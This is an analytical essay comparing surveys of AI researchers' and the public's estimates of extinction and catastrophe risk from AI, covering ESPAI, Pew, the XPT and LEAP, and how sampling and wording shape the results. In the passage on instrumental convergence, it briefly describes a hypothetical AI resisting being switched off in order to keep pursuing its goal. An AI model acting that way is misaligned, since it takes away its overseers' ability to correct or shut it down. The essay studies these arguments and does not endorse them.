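If people chose whichever of the five outcomes they thought most likely, the public's average probability for "extremely bad" could lie anywhere between about 3% and 57%, leaving out the 18% who said they didn't know. The range is wide because people who chose "extremely bad" could have given it any probability from 20% to 100%, and those who chose another outcome could have given it anything from 0% to 50%.

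It is easier to convert the researchers' probabilities into a share of people. In the 2023 round of ESPAI, one in ten researchers gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 25% chance. A researcher who gave them less than 25% could have considered them the most likely of the five outcomes only if she split her probabilities almost evenly. So probably no more than a tenth of researchers would have chosen "extremely bad", compared with 12% of the public, or 15% of those with an opinion. The difference is small and the surveys were five years apart, so it is weak evidence of which group was more alarmed.

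Zhang and Dafoe also made the answers comparable by putting both groups' answers on a scale from −2 (extremely bad) to 2 (extremely good). The researchers averaged 0.08 and the public −0.17. But this scale, too, measures general attitude rather than fear of extinction.

The same survey suggests that the public might also give a higher probability of catastrophe by a fixed date because it expects advanced AI sooner. Its median respondent gave a 54% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2028, while researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a 50% chance only by 2061. The definition given to the public was easier to satisfy, but Zhang and Dafoe doubted that this explained so large a difference, and a pilot survey with another definition gave similar results.

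Different expectations about whether HLMI will arrive this century probably don't explain why the medians differed in 2023. By then, researchers saw a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, and their median for extremely bad outcomes was only 5% even when they were asked to assume that HLMI would exist. Such expectations can still affect estimates of extinction risk by 2100. If one person is sure that HLMI will arrive this century and another gives it a one-in-three chance, they could estimate the risk at 15% and 5% while agreeing on how dangerous HLMI would be.

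### How quickly opinion moves

Most of the large researcher surveys date from 2023 and 2024, while the newest polls of the public are from September 2026. One way to judge how much this matters is to look at a question that a pollster has repeated. Pew Research Center has asked Americans six times how they feel about the increased use of AI in daily life, and Pew Research Center (2026) gives the full series:

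| Survey date | More concerned than excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 9% |

Kennedy and colleagues describe a rise in concern from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025. Pew worded the question slightly differently in 2021, but the 2022 figure was almost the same as the 2021 one. The whole increase came between December 2022 and August 2023, as people were getting to know ChatGPT. A public poll from before 2023 is therefore a poor match for a researcher survey from after 2023.

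Overall public concern about AI has been flat since 2023, but opinion has shifted within age groups and on particular dangers. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, while among people aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% to 47%. The share of the public expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 64% to 71% between 2024 and 2026, and YouGov found liberals much more worried about human extinction in 2026 than in 2023. Fear of catastrophe may therefore have changed even though general concern did not.

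Public concern jumped between Grace and colleagues' 2022 and 2023 surveys, but the researcher median held steady, so researchers and the public seem to have reacted differently to the same events. The steady median is weak evidence that researchers' views are stable, because a median can stay at a round number while many individual answers change. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, cautions that results only a few years old may no longer be valid, because progress is fast and views shift with it.

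LEAP provides a more recent check. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the same members rated how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale that puts electricity at level 8 and the rise of humans at level 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89 and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. These ratings measure importance rather than danger, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that LEAP's experts gave AI catastrophe a much higher probability if progress was rapid than if it was slow. Researchers may well have become more alarmed since 2023. If so, comparing old researcher data with new public polls overstates the public's alarm relative to researchers'.

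Some comparisons should therefore be dropped:

- ESPAI's 5% from 2023, or the London survey's 3.4% from 2024, against the Quinnipiac and Politico polls of September 2026.
- The 64% of Americans who said in September 2026 that AI was developing too fast, against the 35% of researchers who preferred slower progress in 2023, as a measure of how far apart the groups are now.
- Zhang and Dafoe's 12% as a figure for today's public, since they asked more than four years before the jump in concern.

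The four-month gap between the Rethink Priorities poll of June 2023 and the ESPAI round of October 2023 matters little, because the public's general attitude barely changed over the following year. Bao's comparison is older, but both halves came before the jump, so it can still be used to describe opinion before ChatGPT.

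## Who is counted as an AI researcher and who as the public

Whether experts look more alarmed than the public depends on which experts a survey includes. In 2023, the typical author at a leading AI venue put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 5%, while the typical American adult put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 15%. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related work, asked attendees for a similar probability. The median of 59 answers was 25%.

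### What makes someone an expert

| Survey | Who qualified as an expert | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, 2023 | Authors who published in 2022 at one of six leading AI venues | 2,778 |
| London survey, 2024 | Authors of papers in four AI categories of arXiv, an online archive of research | 4,260 |
| Pew, 2024 | US residents who spoke or published at one of 21 AI conferences | 1,013 |
| XPT, 2022 | Specialists in AI or another global risk who joined a forecasting tournament | 89 |
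| Summit, 2026 | Attendees who agreed to share their answers | 59 |

ESPAI surveyed only researchers who had had a paper accepted by a selective conference or journal within the previous year. O'Donovan and colleagues sampled much more broadly. They collected 165,226 names from papers on AI, machine learning, computer vision and language processing posted on arXiv since 2020, and emailed a random 99,516 of them. Their respondents included scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study its effects. Three-quarters said their job mostly involved AI, and 32 said it did not involve AI at all.

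The 21 conferences from which Pew Research Center drew its experts (*Methodology*, 2025) include leading academic meetings, but also trade events such as the AI in Finance Summit New York and the AI and Big Data Expo. A speaker at a trade event may sell or manage AI without researching it, and has a commercial reason to be hopeful. Pew's experts were far more optimistic than the public, but their optimism is not purely the view of researchers.

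The XPT's experts had unusually close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated AI catastrophe as one of the world's most pressing problems. Of the 89 experts, 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The 89 included specialists in other dangers, such as nuclear war, so the share among the AI experts alone could be higher or lower. Even so, the AI experts' median forecast was a 3% chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100, slightly below the ESPAI figure, although ESPAI also counted disempowerment.

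Answers at the Summit were much higher, ranging from 5%, which was the median answer in ESPAI, to 95%. Nine of the 59 respondents gave 70% or more. The organisers acknowledged that their respondents had probably already concluded that these dangers deserved dedicated work. People who thought the risk of extinction was negligible would have had little reason to make a career of preventing it or to attend the meeting.

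The Summit's 25% is also not strictly an estimate of the danger from AI, because the question was about human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 and did not name a cause. One respondent thought full extinction fairly hard to bring about and put most of the probability on side effects of technological progress, such as a nuclear war after civilisation had collapsed. The survey was also done more than two years after the ESPAI round and the Rethink Priorities poll. But these complications do not easily explain a fivefold difference from the conference authors, given how the organisers chose whom to invite.

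### When a few names stand for a profession

According to Kestin and Soares, hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders signed the Center for AI Safety's May 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The list doesn't show that AI researchers in general fear extinction, though such prominent names can easily give that impression.

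But the profession is very large. Grace and colleagues found about 21,800 authors at just six venues in a single year, so even a thousand signatures from those authors would have come from fewer than 5% of them. Many researchers probably never received an invitation to sign the statement, so those who did not sign may still have agreed with it. A list of signatures therefore can't show how common an opinion is.

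The statement also contains no probability, so a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could sign it as readily as one who puts it at 50%. In a July 2023 YouGov poll that Kestin and Soares cite, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the same sentence. The signatures are therefore no evidence that the signatories were more alarmed than the voters.

Individual experts are an even worse guide to what AI experts believe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, with Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, who puts it below 1%. Readers could get opposite impressions of expert opinion depending on which man a journalist quoted, even if the quote was accurate.

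Eminent researchers may in fact see more danger than their colleagues. ESPAI provides a weak test of this, because Grace and colleagues looked up citation counts for a sample of the people they invited. Those with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely as the average to respond. Among respondents, most of the characteristics the team looked up made little difference to how good or bad they expected HLMI to be, and the team did not single out citations as an exception. Hinton and Bengio have far more than 1,000 citations, though, so this is only weak evidence about the most famous scientists.

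People who are very worried may also misjudge how many others agree with them. In the XPT, the participants most concerned about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of the danger. Someone who talks mainly with worried people could sincerely report that most experts are afraid.

### The dispute over response rates

Most researchers ignore survey invitations, and those who accept may hold unusual opinions. Critics of ESPAI suspect that people worried about AI were especially keen to take part. Katja Grace responds to them in the AI Impacts FAQ, where she also compares her survey's 15% response rate with 4% for the London survey. O'Donovan and colleagues report their own rate as 7.6%.

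The two response rates for the London survey are based on the same 99,516 invitations. Of the people invited, 7,595 (7.6%) started the survey and 5,318 (5.3%) finished it. The team analysed 4,260 responses (4.3%) after excluding people who had not ticked "yes" on the consent form. The published percentages are based on those 4,260 responses, so 4.3% is the better figure to compare with ESPAI's. The difference matters little for ESPAI, where 15% of the people contacted entered at least one answer and 14% reached the last question.

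A low response rate doesn't by itself make a survey misleading. When Pew Research Center surveyed the public in 2024, 91% of the panel members it selected took part, but the rate was 3% if you count everyone who had refused to join the panel or had dropped out. Pew could check its sample against known facts about the American population, such as age and education, and give more weight to groups with too few respondents. Nobody has such figures for AI experts, so Pew didn't weight the answers of its 1,013 experts, about 13% of those it had emailed, and warned that the results represent only the experts who responded.

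The important question is whether the people who answered think differently from those who did not. Grace offers several reasons to doubt that worried researchers produced the 5% median:

- The invitation did not mention risk, so most recipients could not have known that there would be questions about extinction.
- Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Even if the least worried 5% had all dropped out, and another 5% had skipped the later extinction question, the median would still have been 5%.
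- Researchers who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. At most, the subject had come up in conversation a few times.

The last of these is the most persuasive. People who have barely thought about a danger are unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey because they are afraid of it. Grace would expect people who work on AI safety to say they had thought about the subject "a great deal". Only 10.3% of respondents gave that answer, so campaigners can't have been a large part of the sample.

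However, this evidence doesn't rule out that sceptics stayed away. Thomas Dietterich, for one, read the questions and declined. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined a link where they could explain why. Two of the 12 who used it said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as support for slowing AI down. Twelve people out of tens of thousands are too few to show how common that motive was, but non-respondents need only have been somewhat more sceptical than respondents to lower the median. About 42% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes less than a 5% chance. If 52% of non-respondents would have done the same, the median for everyone contacted would have been below 5%.

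This dispute matters less for the reversal claim than it seems to, though. If worried researchers were more likely to respond than sceptics, then researchers as a whole are less worried than ESPAI suggests, and the public's median of 15% is even further above theirs. To argue from response bias that researchers are more alarmed than the public, one would have to show that worried researchers were less likely to respond.

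There are only slight signs that uneven response rates skewed the results. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely as the average to respond, but those who did gave the same median as academics, 5%. People in Asia were 84% as likely as the average to respond, and respondents who took their first degree there gave a median of 10%, compared with 5% for those from North America and Europe. More answers from Asia might have raised the overall figures a little, but even the Asian median was below the public's 15%.

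### Which members of the public

Pew recruits its panel by writing to randomly selected postal addresses and inviting the adult in each household who has the next birthday, so people who feel strongly about AI can't volunteer for it. Researchers with smaller budgets often use paid online panels such as Prolific, which people choose to join. Others survey whoever comes to an event.

The choice of whom to count as the public can decide which side looks more worried. The XPT's sample of college graduates gave a median of 2% for extinction from AI by 2100, and Rethink Priorities' sample of all American adults gave 15%. ESPAI's 5% makes researchers look more alarmed than the graduates but less alarmed than Rethink Priorities' adults. The two public surveys differed in more than their samples, so education may not be the reason for the gap. But graduates represent the whole public poorly, so the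 15% deserves more weight as a description of American adults, despite doubts about what people mean by such numbers.

Kestin and Soares provide a clearer example, because they compare groups that responded to the same wording of the Center for AI Safety's sentence. About 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with it in 2024, compared with 70% of American voters in 2023. Of 89 people who came to a March 2026 talk at Harvard about the danger of extinction from AI, 93% agreed before the talk began. Few people in any of these groups would have been AI researchers, so a careless writer could report any of the three figures as the opinion of "the public".

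Rising concern over time can't explain why the undergraduates asked in 2024 agreed so much less often than the voters asked in 2023, even though the dates differ and AI advanced a great deal between 2023 and 2026. The undergraduates' answers also don't fit the idea that better-educated people see more danger, although students at one university are weak evidence about education in general. The high figure for the audience is easier to explain, because these people had chosen to come.

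### Whether understanding AI brings worry

A test of Paul Graham's remark that people who understand AI well worry more about it has to separate knowledge of how AI works from familiarity with the arguments that it could cause a catastrophe. An engineer may train large models every day without having read an argument that AI could cause human extinction, while a philosophy student may know those arguments well but be unable to code. Either of them may also have worried about AI before learning about the technology or the arguments.

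All ESPAI respondents had published AI research, so the survey's question about prior thought mainly measures how familiar they were with the arguments. On the questions about extinction or disempowerment, Grace and colleagues report a median of 9% for researchers who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about smarter-than-human machines, and 5% for those who had thought little about them. On the question that assumed HLMI would exist, both groups gave extremely bad outcomes a median of 5%. Those who had thought more were therefore at most somewhat more worried, and the difference was about as large as that between researchers educated in Asia and those educated in Europe.

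Grace and colleagues also report a much larger difference, with 71% of the researchers who had thought a lot giving extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. These percentages can't be correct if the medians are, because a group in which 71% give more than 10% must have a median above 10%, and they report a median of 5%. The figures for extremely good outcomes also conflict with their medians. The comparison would otherwise be the survey's best evidence for Graham's premise, but it's safer to set it aside.

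In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field examined knowledge more directly by surveying 111 AI experts, most of them academics, on how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety. One of the safety terms was instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent systems to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal is. For example, a machine whose only task is to cut a factory's costs has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't cut costs once it is off.

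This idea is central to the argument that people could lose control of advanced AI, yet 63% of the experts had never heard of it or had heard only the name. Another 21% knew it well or fairly well. The paper's abstract misstates this result by giving 21% as the share who had heard of the term at all.

Field found that the experts' opinions formed two clusters. Some experts saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. Others saw AI as an uncontrollable agent. They tended to think that advanced systems would develop a drive to preserve themselves and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

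Experts who knew the safety terms were less likely to see AI as just a tool. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI catastrophe may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

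That may be true of some experts, but the link is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so about 5% of the variation in one answer is associated with the other (0.23 squared).

Much of even this weak link could come from the roughly one in ten respondents who worked on AI safety. Field found most of them through a Cambridge fellowship programme that also funded the survey. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means strong agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, they averaged 1.6, compared with 3.3 for academics and 3.6 for people in industry. They also knew the safety terms much better, but people often go into AI safety because they are already worried, and then learn its vocabulary. Field emailed 1,090 people, of whom about 10% responded, and acknowledges that those interested in safety may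 have been more likely to respond.

The most concerned experts knew the machine-learning terms slightly less well than the others did, which if anything counts against Graham's premise. So if "understanding AI" means knowing how current systems work, Field's results give no reason to think that it makes people worry. They offer some support only if "understanding AI" means knowing the AI safety literature, much of which consists of reasons to worry.

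In the London survey, researchers' main worries about AI varied more visibly with what they expected from it than with how much they knew about it. Those who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable were more likely than others to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%) and less likely to name hype (2% against 10%). Nothing in the survey suggests that either group understood AI better, and equally skilled researchers can disagree about whether current methods will lead to human-level machines.

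O'Donovan and colleagues consider their results consistent with the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's idea that the people closest to a technology are less certain about it than people one step removed. They found that researchers' hopes and fears were more varied than those in the public debate. But varied views don't show that individual researchers are uncertain. Yampolskiy and LeCun, for example, disagree completely, and neither seems to have much doubt.

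Uncertainty doesn't necessarily make people more worried, either. Suppose a researcher finds two theories equally plausible, one on which extinction is impossible and one on which it has a 10% chance. Her overall estimate is 5%, which is higher than that of a colleague who is sure of the first theory but lower than that of one who is sure of the second. MacKenzie's contrast is also with people one step removed, who might be managers or investors, rather than with the general public. Members of the public often have no settled view. On a question about the data that companies should be allowed to use to train AI, 25% of the British public answered "don't know", compared with 5% of the London survey's researchers.

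To test whether learning about the danger causes worry, Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short texts. These included a passage by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on machines that pursue the wrong goals, and a news article that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but too little to distinguish from chance, and only 87 people got that far in the survey. AI Impacts had similarly found that a single argument barely changed ordinary Americans' views.

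A longer discussion had more effect at the Harvard event. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the case for expecting extinction, Greg Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and then the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares matched the before and after answers of 89 of the roughly 180 people present. Before the event, the median estimate among these 89 for the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, if AI companies proceeded largely unimpeded, was in the 40–60% range. Afterwards it was in the 60–80% range, which is the source of the 70% figure.

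| Earlier acquaintance with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% |

Before the talk, people who knew the arguments well were not significantly more worried than people who barely knew them. This counts against Graham's premise but doesn't refute it, because people who had heard the arguments and found them silly probably didn't attend. After the talk, those who had already known the arguments best gave lower estimates on average than the newcomers. The self-described experts were the only group in which nobody became more worried, but there were just ten of them and only two changed their answer.

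The newcomers' change of mind is the clearest sign in these surveys that hearing the case for catastrophe can make people more worried. But there was no comparison group that heard a different talk, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. The newcomers also spent the hour on arguments about what AI might do, so they would have learned little about how to build it.

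## Surveys that put the same questions to both groups

When AI experts and the public answer the same question at about the same time, differences in wording, time limit or date can't explain a gap between them. Very few surveys about AI catastrophe allow this comparison. The two that come closest are both run by the Forecasting Research Institute: the XPT, from 2022, and LEAP, which began in 2025. In the XPT, AI experts thought extinction from AI slightly more likely than the public did. In LEAP, experts thought a serious AI accident or attack much more likely than the public did, but such an event could kill as few as 50 people.

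### Extinction forecasts in 2022

The tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its question about human extinction caused by AI drew answers from 29 AI experts and 88 superforecasters. The institute also surveyed its public sample of 912 college graduates. The medians were:

| Extinction caused by AI | AI experts | Public | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.02% | 0.001% | 0.0001% |
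| By 2050 | 1.1% | 1% | 0.03% |
| By 2100 | 3% | 2% | 0.38% |

For 2100, the experts' median was one and a half times the public's, while the superforecasters' median was about a fifth of the public's. The experts were therefore more alarmed than the public, which is consistent with the reversal claim. Comparing ESPAI with separate polls of Americans gave the opposite result.

But a lead of one percentage point means little in a group this small and divided. Apart from two outliers, the AI experts' answers for 2100 ranged from about 1 in 1,000 to near certainty. The median of their 29 answers is the fifteenth highest, so replacing two of the more worried experts with two sceptics would have moved it down two places, possibly below the public's 2%. The superforecasters disagreed even more. Their highest estimate was about 100 billion times their lowest nonzero one.

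The gap for 2030 looks more striking because the experts' median was twenty times the public's. But the public's median rises a thousandfold by 2050, and few people can have thought the danger would grow that fast. Many respondents probably typed either 1% or a number close to zero. With few answers in between, the median can jump from one to the other when a small number of people change their answers.

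The public also gave far lower estimates of extinction when the institute changed the answer format, and nobody knows how much the same change would have lowered the experts' estimates. Unlike the public, the experts had months to think and briefing materials that listed seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI, four of which were 5%. That list may have drawn some of them towards 5%, although the superforecasters had the same materials and gave a median of 0.38%.

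The tournament is better evidence on whether knowing the arguments makes people worry. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that experts and superforecasters spent four months discussing their forecasts, with incentives to share their best arguments, and that neither group changed the other's estimates much. The estimates should have converged if the superforecasters had been calm only because nobody had explained the danger to them, or if the experts had been worried only because nobody had challenged them.

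Karger and colleagues suspect that participants were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, which is easier when they can't be proven wrong for decades. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, so it is hard to tell who is right from their short-term forecasts.

### How LEAP works

LEAP began in June 2025 and asks five or six questions roughly every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's methods and first three rounds, or waves. Each question comes with background information and detailed rules for deciding what happened, so that respondents who disagree are forecasting the same event. Even so, the team had to drop a question about the use of AI in school lessons because so many respondents had misunderstood it.

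Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and members of the public earn $8 per survey. Accurate forecasts can also win prizes, which give people a reason to answer carefully about 2027 or 2030. The prizes give them little reason to do so for 2100, and a correct forecast of human extinction could not be rewarded because no one would be alive to receive the prize.

By November 2025, 339 experts had completed at least one LEAP survey: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Murphy and colleagues give the four categories equal weight, so computer scientists account for a quarter of the expert results, and economists and AI policy experts together account for half. An economist who studies automation may not know how to train a language model. LEAP's experts therefore fit Graham's "people who understand it well" less closely than ESPAI's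 respondents do.

In the first three waves, the four kinds of expert gave similar forecasts, and the differences were rarely statistically significant. The questions covered topics such as how much electricity AI would use and whether it would help to solve famous problems in mathematics. They did not cover catastrophe, so the experts could still disagree about the risk of extinction.

The same caution applies to the influence of effective altruism. Murphy and colleagues found that 28% of responding experts had ties to the movement, compared with 14% of those invited. When they reduced the group's weight to 12% of the results, the overall forecasts hardly changed. But ties to a movement concerned with extinction should matter far more for a question about mass deaths than for one about electricity, so the check from the early waves can't rule out an effect on the later risk forecasts.

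The public group has about 1,400 members, most of whom had worked hard on the institute's earlier research projects, some lasting several weeks. To make the group more varied, the team recruited extra Republicans over 50 and extra people with no education beyond high school. It then weighted the answers to match the American population by age, sex, race, income, education and party. These weights don't correct for differences between people who enjoy spending weeks on forecasting and people who don't.

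LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had responses from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Only 63 of the experts were computer scientists, but that is more than twice the number of AI experts who answered the XPT's extinction question.

### A serious AI accident or attack by 2050

In wave 9 of its survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median answer was 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public.

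This gap is much clearer than the XPT's, and its direction fits the reversal claim. But the event is far less severe than extinction. A single air crash or a long power cut could meet the definition, while a catastrophe that killed 10% of humanity would take more than 800 million lives, at least 16 million times the minimum here. The panellists mostly had ordinary disasters in mind, most often AI errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks, followed by harm from military systems. Transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon ranked lower.

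The difference between the groups also shrinks when expressed as a yearly risk. If the chance is the same every year from mid-2026 to the end of 2050, the experts' 62% corresponds to about 3.9% a year, the superforecasters' 70% to about 4.8%, and the public's 35% to about 1.7%. Someone who puts the yearly chance of such an event at 1 in 25 doesn't obviously dread AI, even though that risk adds up to better than even odds over nearly 25 years.

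The experts' views on timing fit this simple model surprisingly well. They gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it occurred, would come by 2035. Half of 62% is 31%, and a steady risk of 3.9% a year from mid-2026 also reaches 31% by the end of 2035. So the experts' median doesn't depend on a sudden jump in danger when machines overtake people, though such a jump is central to many arguments about extinction.

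The two groups may have interpreted the same wording differently. An engineer might count a blackout caused by faulty prediction software as AI-driven, while her neighbour thinks only of a machine that attacks people. The neighbour would then give a lower probability partly because he is forecasting a rarer event. LEAP's detailed rules should reduce this problem, but the abandoned question about schools shows that they can't be relied on to remove it.

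### The death of a tenth of humanity

Wave 9 also included a question about AI catastrophe in the strict sense, the death of over a tenth of humanity within five years. Forecasters gave one answer assuming slow AI progress up to 2030, with AI only a capable assistant, and another assuming rapid progress, with AI able to match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) adds the experts' median forecasts without either assumption.

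| Expert median for an AI catastrophe | Slow progress | No assumption | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

The institute's published highlights don't include the public's median answer to this question or separate figures for computer scientists. So although both experts and the public answered it in LEAP, the highlights don't show which group was more alarmed about catastrophe. The 35% and 62% figures for the smaller event don't show this either, because a group can expect more accidents without expecting more mass death.

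The missing figures would be especially useful because the question fixes the speed of AI progress. If the public gave a lower probability than the experts overall but the same 10% in the rapid scenario, that would suggest the public expects slower progress, not that it considers powerful AI safer. If the public gave a lower figure in both scenarios, it would be less alarmed about the same technology.

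The experts' 5% by 2100 equals the ESPAI median, but ESPAI asked about a different outcome, extinction or disempowerment. Estimates can change substantially with the outcome chosen. According to the *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, superforecasters in 2022 gave an AI catastrophe by 2100 a median probability of 2.13%, more than five times their figure for extinction.

In their written explanations, optimistic and pessimistic forecasters agreed that faster progress was more dangerous because governments and society would have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether events would lead to the deaths of 10% of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and frighten governments into imposing safeguards. Someone with that view could consistently give a high probability to the harm event in the previous question and a low probability to the catastrophe,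 because the harm event would make the catastrophe less likely.

Experts also thought AI would account for more of humanity's total risk in the rapid scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated each person's probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 as a share of their probability of a catastrophe from any cause. The median share was about 67% with rapid progress and 30% with slow progress.

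It is harder to tell how likely the experts thought rapid progress was. In the first wave, LEAP asked its members to predict what the panel would say in 2030 about the speed of progress, and they gave the rapid scenario 23% on average. The Forecasting Research Institute reported this as the experts' probability of rapid progress, but someone who expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" may be almost sure that most of the panel won't. After readers criticised how *Introducing LEAP* presented the answers, the institute revised both that post and the report.

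### Greater hope and a higher estimate of harm

A month before Wave 9, LEAP had asked the same panel about AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The experts and superforecasters, who would go on to give higher probabilities of serious harm, were also more hopeful than the public:

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share expecting a somewhat or very positive effect on the US (Wave 8) | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
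| Median chance of an event killing 50 people or costing $100 billion by 2050 (Wave 9) | 62% | 70% | 35% |

These answers are consistent, because the United States could suffer a cyberattack that cost $100 billion and still be much better off after 20 years of AI. Cars kill tens of thousands of Americans every year, but most Americans would still say cars have been good for the country. As with the researchers in the London survey, people who expect AI to do more have reason to expect both more benefit and more harm from it.

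The panel also expected AI to bring greater benefits if it progressed faster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives the experts' medians from Wave 10, which ran in June and July 2026, for the same slow and rapid scenarios. They expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 with slow progress and 500,000 with rapid progress. They expected American life expectancy in 2100 to be 85 years with slow progress and 95 with rapid progress. They therefore expected people to live longest, if all went well, in the scenario where they also saw the highest chance of mass death.

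Despite their optimism, they expected people around the world to be about as satisfied with their lives in 2040 as today, however fast AI advanced. In Wave 8, 68.4% of experts and 66.7% of the public thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

These results show that the panel as a whole was both more hopeful and more inclined to expect harm, but not that most individual experts were both. At least half of the experts put the probability of the harm event at 62% or more, and 57.5% expected a positive effect on the country. If the same people answered both waves, at least 7.5% of the experts must be in both groups. The true overlap is probably much larger, since it would be odd if nearly all the optimists expected little harm, but confirming this would require individual answers.

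The Wave 8 figures also give a reason to doubt that LEAP's public sample is typical. On a similar question in 2024, Pew found that 56% of experts and 17% of the public expected a positive effect. LEAP's experts gave almost the same answer as Pew's, but its public was more than twice as likely as Pew's to expect a positive effect. Concern in Pew's repeated surveys stayed flat in between, so Americans in general don't seem to have warmed to AI. Differences in the answer options may have contributed. Otherwise, the most likely explanation is that people who enjoy forecasting projects feel better about AI than other Americans do, even after weighting. A more typical sample might also have answered the Wave 9 harm question differently, though it's hard to say in which direction.

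### Whether forecasting habits explain the gap

Superforecasters, who earned that title by predicting geopolitical events, not by studying AI, gave the highest estimate in Wave 9, at 70%. If knowledge of AI were what made people expect serious harm from it, their estimate should have fallen between those of the experts and the public. People evidently don't need to be AI specialists to think such an event likely.

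Their forecasting habits are a plausible explanation. A practised forecaster notices that the definition requires only 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage and allows almost 25 years, so she estimates a modest yearly risk and adds it up over that period. Someone in a hurry may see the words "AI-driven event", think how unusual that sounds, and answer 35%.

The same habits could explain why superforecasters were well below the public on extinction in 2022 and well above it on the smaller event in 2026. Superforecasters gave extinction 0.38% and the harm event 70%, a ratio of more than 180, while the public gave them 2% and 35%, a ratio of less than 20. This comparison is rough because the years and samples were different and superforecasters came to expect more from AI in the meantime. But it suggests that skilled forecasters distinguish more sharply than the public does between a likely accident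 and the end of humanity, not that the public is generally calmer about AI.

In the XPT, the AI experts gave higher estimates of extinction risk than the public, while the superforecasters gave lower ones. A forecasting habit that lowers estimates of extraordinary events can't explain the experts' higher estimates. Their beliefs about AI, or the paths that led them into the field, are more likely to matter.

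Expectations of AI progress could also explain the Wave 9 gap, since someone who thinks AI will still be fairly limited in the 2030s will expect it to cause fewer disasters. In Wave 8, the panel predicted when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median year was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. The groups fell in the same order in Wave 9, with superforecasters giving the highest probability of serious harm and the public the lowest.

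The groups fall in the same order by time spent on the surveys. In the first three waves, the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each survey, the median expert 44 and the median member of the public 29. With only three groups, nobody can tell from the medians whether forecasting skill, expected progress or time spent explains the differences between them. By Wave 9 the superforecasters had also been answering questions about AI for almost a year, so they had probably learned a good deal about the subject.

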